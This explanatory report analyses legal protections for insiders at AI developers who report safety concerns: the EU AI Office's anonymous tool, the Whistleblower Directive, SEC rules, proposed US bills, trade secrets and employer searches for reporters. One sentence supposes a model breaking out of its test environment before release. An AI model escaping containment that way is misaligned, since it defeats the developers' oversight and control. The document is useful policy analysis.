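A reporter can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The tool has a secure inbox where the reporter can follow the case and answer questions without giving a name. Pingen reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. The office then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to explain what it has done.

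According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Commission on the tool's policies and says it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

The Commission has promised certified encryption, but its page doesn't explain what the tool encrypts or who holds the keys. The Commission says its *DMA whistleblower tool*, a similar tool for reports about large online platforms, encrypts data in transit and at rest. If the AI Office's tool works the same way, someone who intercepts a report or steals a disk can't read it, but the server can probably decrypt it, as with today's SecureDrop.

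The Commission's page also doesn't mention whether the server records internet addresses, which Tor would hide if the site accepts Tor connections. An outside company may help run the whistleblower tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found the copyright notice of a software company, EQS Group, on the AI Office's separate complaints tool, and the whistleblower tool may use the same software.

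Choosing the right form matters because the complaints tool and a third channel, for companies that build products on someone else's model, both require a name.

The Commission's page gives no figures for how many reports the tool has received, so there is little evidence of whether insiders trust it.

### What an investigation reveals to the company

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

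A company can infer from such a request that somebody has reported it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act and put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would include many chatbots. When the Office requests information about these systems, it has to state its purpose and specify what it wants. If it asks for the results of a test run on 12 May, and only 12 people knew about that test, the company can narrow its suspects to those 12.

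Besides asking for a whole year of results, the Office could send the same request to several developers at once. Regular requests would help even more, because a company that receives one every quarter has less reason to think that a report prompted any particular request.

If the Office moves towards a penalty, the company can ask to see the evidence. The amended Act excludes confidential information and the Office's internal documents from this right, but it also lets the Office disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A leaked memo containing a canary trap could therefore return to the company that set it. The Office can reduce this risk by treating the leaked memo as a lead and demanding the company's own copy. Developers have a strong claim to see the evidence, since a memo's author may have misunderstood the test it describes.

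Old reports could also become easier to trace. PPC Land reports that, in the channel used by companies that build on other models, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file. If it keeps anonymous reports for as long, the text will still exist when AI models are better at recognising authors.

### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, which requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, adds breaches of the Act to those areas.

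The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 87, but they postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Insiders can't report breaches of those rules until they apply, but the rules for general-purpose models are already in force.

The Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They can report a breach that has happened, one that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, written for AI insiders, gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful model has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the Act.

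The guide warns that it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. A report about a model that breaks out of its test environment before release might therefore not be protected.

To be protected, a reporter must also either work in the EU or have an EU contract. An engineer who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract can use the AI Office's tool but can't rely on the Directive if the employer retaliates.

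Each EU country can decide whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports. But if someone reports anonymously and their employer later identifies them, they have the same protection from retaliation as someone who gave their name.

Without the reporter's explicit consent, those who receive a report may not reveal the reporter's identity, or anything from which someone could deduce it, to anyone except authorised staff. This rule would cover a quotation from a meeting that only three people attended.

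National or EU law can require an authority to disclose a reporter's identity during an investigation or court case, for example to let the accused defend themselves. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain why in writing. An authority that never learned the reporter's name can't disclose it, but may still have to disclose the report's contents.

These duties bind national authorities and companies, but the AI Office is an EU body. AIWI reports that the Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily. The Directive does protect people from retaliation when they report to EU bodies, under the same conditions as when they report to a national authority.

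People can also keep their protection if they go public in some circumstances, for example when they have reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or there is a risk of irreversible damage. An engineer who learns that a dangerous model is due for release in three weeks might qualify, but would have to convince a court that their belief was reasonable.

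How well this works depends on national laws. By April 2026 all 27 member states had passed laws to implement the Directive, but none fully complied with it, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission is now evaluating the Directive. The results are expected by the end of the year and could lead to a revision, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*.

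### The SEC's whistleblower programme

The United States has a strong system for reporting anonymously to a government, but it was built for financial misconduct. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025. The average is about $5 million per person, though a few very large awards raise it.

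Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous tipster who wants an award needs a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip without the client's name. The SEC can send questions through the lawyer, who keeps the tipster's identity confidential. The tipster can therefore remain anonymous to the SEC at least until it is ready to pay the award, when it has to learn who they are.

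The lawyer can also edit the account to protect the client, and the SEC knows that a real person has signed the form under penalty of perjury.

A separate SEC rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the SEC often charges companies whose agreements don't make an exception for reports to it. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC arguing that OpenAI's agreements broke the agency's rules.

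The main limitation is that the SEC protects investors. Suppose a developer releases a model that can help someone plan a devastating cyberattack. If the company told investors that the model had passed its safety tests when it had failed, the SEC might have a case. If it hadn't misled investors, the danger to everyone else would probably not be the SEC's concern. The SEC can also judge technical evidence poorly, since its staff are experts in accounts and markets rather than AI models.

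An engineer who reports to the AI Office may also be able to use the SEC's programme, which requires a separate report. AIWI suggests this for Americans whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders.

### The bills before Congress

AIWI's *We fight for your protection* estimates that about 15,000 people work on frontier AI in the United States, and says the law is unclear about when they can safely report a serious risk. California's SB 53 has since protected some of them, but it sets a high threshold for reportable dangers.

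The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would also cover reports of legal violations and of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model.

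In their example, a company releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The model has weak safeguards, and the company misrepresents the test results. The damage would fall far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, but the danger would probably be substantial and specific.

The standard already applies to federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have not required a catastrophe to be likely before someone may speak up. Illinois uses almost the same wording for all employees in the state. Judges would therefore have earlier cases to guide them, though none involves an AI model.

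The bill would let someone who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement, lost pay and damages. It would also stop companies from using a contract to waive these rights, so an agreement like the one OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign couldn't stop someone from reporting to the government.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger because it also covers contractors, and think it has the best chance of reaching a vote because Congress has to pass the defence bill. They give less praise to the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft.

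All three were still proposals in late August 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Few people have openly opposed the whistleblower bill. The most serious objection to such laws is that they could expose trade secrets. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and legally obtain the competitor's secrets. Publishing a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

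Grassley's bill deals with this by protecting only reports to the company or to appropriate government officials. Someone who goes to a journalist or a watchdog group gets no protection, even if the government has ignored their report. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill probably won't cover fears about highly speculative future harms. An engineer who thinks next year's model may be uncontrollable, but has no test result to show it, would be taking a risk by reporting.

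The bill would also do little to help someone report anonymously. Bullock and Arnold see it as an advantage that the bill places no new duties on companies beyond not retaliating. It would therefore not require developers to provide an anonymous channel, whereas SB 53 does. LawAI recommends that any federal law create a hotline or government office to receive reports about AI, ideally one with experience of handling sensitive information.

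### Proving what the employer knew

Laws against retaliation depend on why the employer acted, so a dismissed employee usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected they had reported something, and that the report contributed to the dismissal. The Department of Labor's rules for complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act use the words "knew or suspected". The better an employee hides their identity when reporting, the harder it is to prove that the employer knew or suspected it was them.

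In the first case, an engineer anonymously reports a failed test that 12 people knew about, stays hidden, and is dismissed a month later. Suppose the company dismisses about 0.5% of its staff in a typical month, and a vindictive employer would dismiss 20% of known reporters within a month of their report. The quick dismissal would then be 40 times as likely under retaliation as by coincidence, but only if the employer knew who had reported. Otherwise, the timing would be no evidence of retaliation.

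The dismissal may well have been a coincidence, in which case the engineer has suffered no retaliation. But the employer could also have suspected all 12 people on the team and closed it for that reason. To sue, the engineer would have to reveal that they made the report, then show that the employer had suspected the team. It is uncertain whether suspicion spread across 12 people would be enough.

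The Whistleblower Directive makes retaliation easier to prove. A person has to establish only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. The Directive doesn't list the employer's knowledge among the things the person has to establish, although an employer that didn't know who reported could use this in its defence.

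An anonymous reporter also needs to be able to prove in court that they made the report. Being able to log in to the AI Office's inbox should be good evidence, and a lawyer can keep a dated copy of the report. An employer that found this evidence could use it to identify the reporter, so the reporter should keep it off work devices.

The law can leave an employee unprotected if the employer wrongly suspects her of reporting. Suppose the company dismisses Ana, the employee who was 65% likely to have written a report according to a comparison of writing styles. There is a 35% chance that she didn't write it, and in that case many laws wouldn't protect her because they cover only people who reported.

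California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because it believes the employee disclosed, or may disclose, a violation. Ana could therefore sue even if she reported nothing, as long as the suspected report was one that the section protects. The Directive is less clear. It covers a reporter's colleagues who could suffer retaliation, which may include Ana, but its presumption of retaliation applies only to someone who made a report.

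If Ana clears herself, the number of suspects falls from 12 to 11 and the company may start looking again. The real reporter then has to choose between staying silent while a colleague loses her job and giving up their own anonymity to help her.

An exposed reporter is in the most danger but has the strongest evidence of retaliation. If the security team searched staff messages for the source of a report and wrote a memo naming the engineer, the engineer's lawyer can demand the memo in court to show what the employer knew and when. If the company said it dismissed the engineer for poor work, it would have to explain why it discovered the poor work in the same week that it identified the engineer as the source.

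Proof that the employer knew about the report doesn't help if no law covers it. An American who told a federal agency about a legal but dangerous practice might prove why they lost their job and still lose the case. Someone whose employer already suspects them may therefore be better off making a named report to an authority that the law recognises. This would give them a clearer claim but end their remaining anonymity, so they should consult a lawyer first.

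### Trade secrets

A report about a model may have to include test results or a description of how the developer trained it, and these are often trade secrets. Under American law, disclosing them can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as LawAI quotes it. The disclosure can reach the official directly or indirectly, so an anonymous tip through a lawyer fits the exception well.

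The exception doesn't cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, or a document sent to a newspaper through SecureDrop. It is also limited to federal, state and local officials, and the ordinary meaning of those words excludes the AI Office's staff. An engineer in California who sends secret test results to the AI Office could therefore take a legal risk that the same report to an American agency would avoid. The engineer could instead describe the suspected breach in general terms and tell the AI Office which records to request.

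The EU's rules give more protection to people within their scope. A reporter may disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking into a server. Authorities may use the secrets only to follow up the report.

The word "necessary" gives developers some protection. An engineer who reports a missing safety test may need to attach the testing plan, but would struggle to justify attaching the model's weights. EU countries must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but if those people report anonymously, they are as hard to identify as honest reporters.

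### Whether an employer may look for the reporter

The Directive doesn't expressly forbid an employer from searching for an anonymous reporter, but some of its rules limit what the employer can do. Staff who run a company's internal reporting channel may not give the security team information that could identify the reporter. EU countries must penalise companies that break this rule or that hinder or try to hinder reporting.

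If the report went to the AI Office instead, the security team might learn of it from a request for information and search its own access logs, without using anything from the company's reporting channel. A court might decide that the search was an attempt to hinder reporting or intimidate staff, or that it broke data protection law, but the Directive's wording doesn't settle the question.

American law has no general ban on searching for a whistleblower either. Rule 21F-17 may prohibit some searches, because it forbids any action that impedes someone from contacting the SEC. In 2017 HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, paid $500,000 to settle SEC charges of improper accounting and impeding whistleblowers. According to the SEC, the bank assumed that a complaint had led to a request for documents, and tried to find out who had complained. It suggested to one suspect that it might not pay their legal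 costs. The case also involved agreements that discouraged staff from claiming whistleblower awards, so it doesn't show that searching for a whistleblower is illegal in itself.

American courts give anonymous speakers some protection when a company asks for help identifying them. In California, a company that wants a website to identify an anonymous critic generally has to produce evidence for its legal claim first. This doesn't protect a reporter whose employer can identify them from its own logs, because the employer doesn't need a court's help.

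A complete ban on searching for the source of a leak would be hard to justify, because a developer that finds its test results online can't tell at first whether a thief or a whistleblower took them. A narrower rule could apply once the developer learns that the information went to a regulator. The developer could still secure its systems and answer the allegations, but would need permission from a court or the regulator before trying to identify the source.
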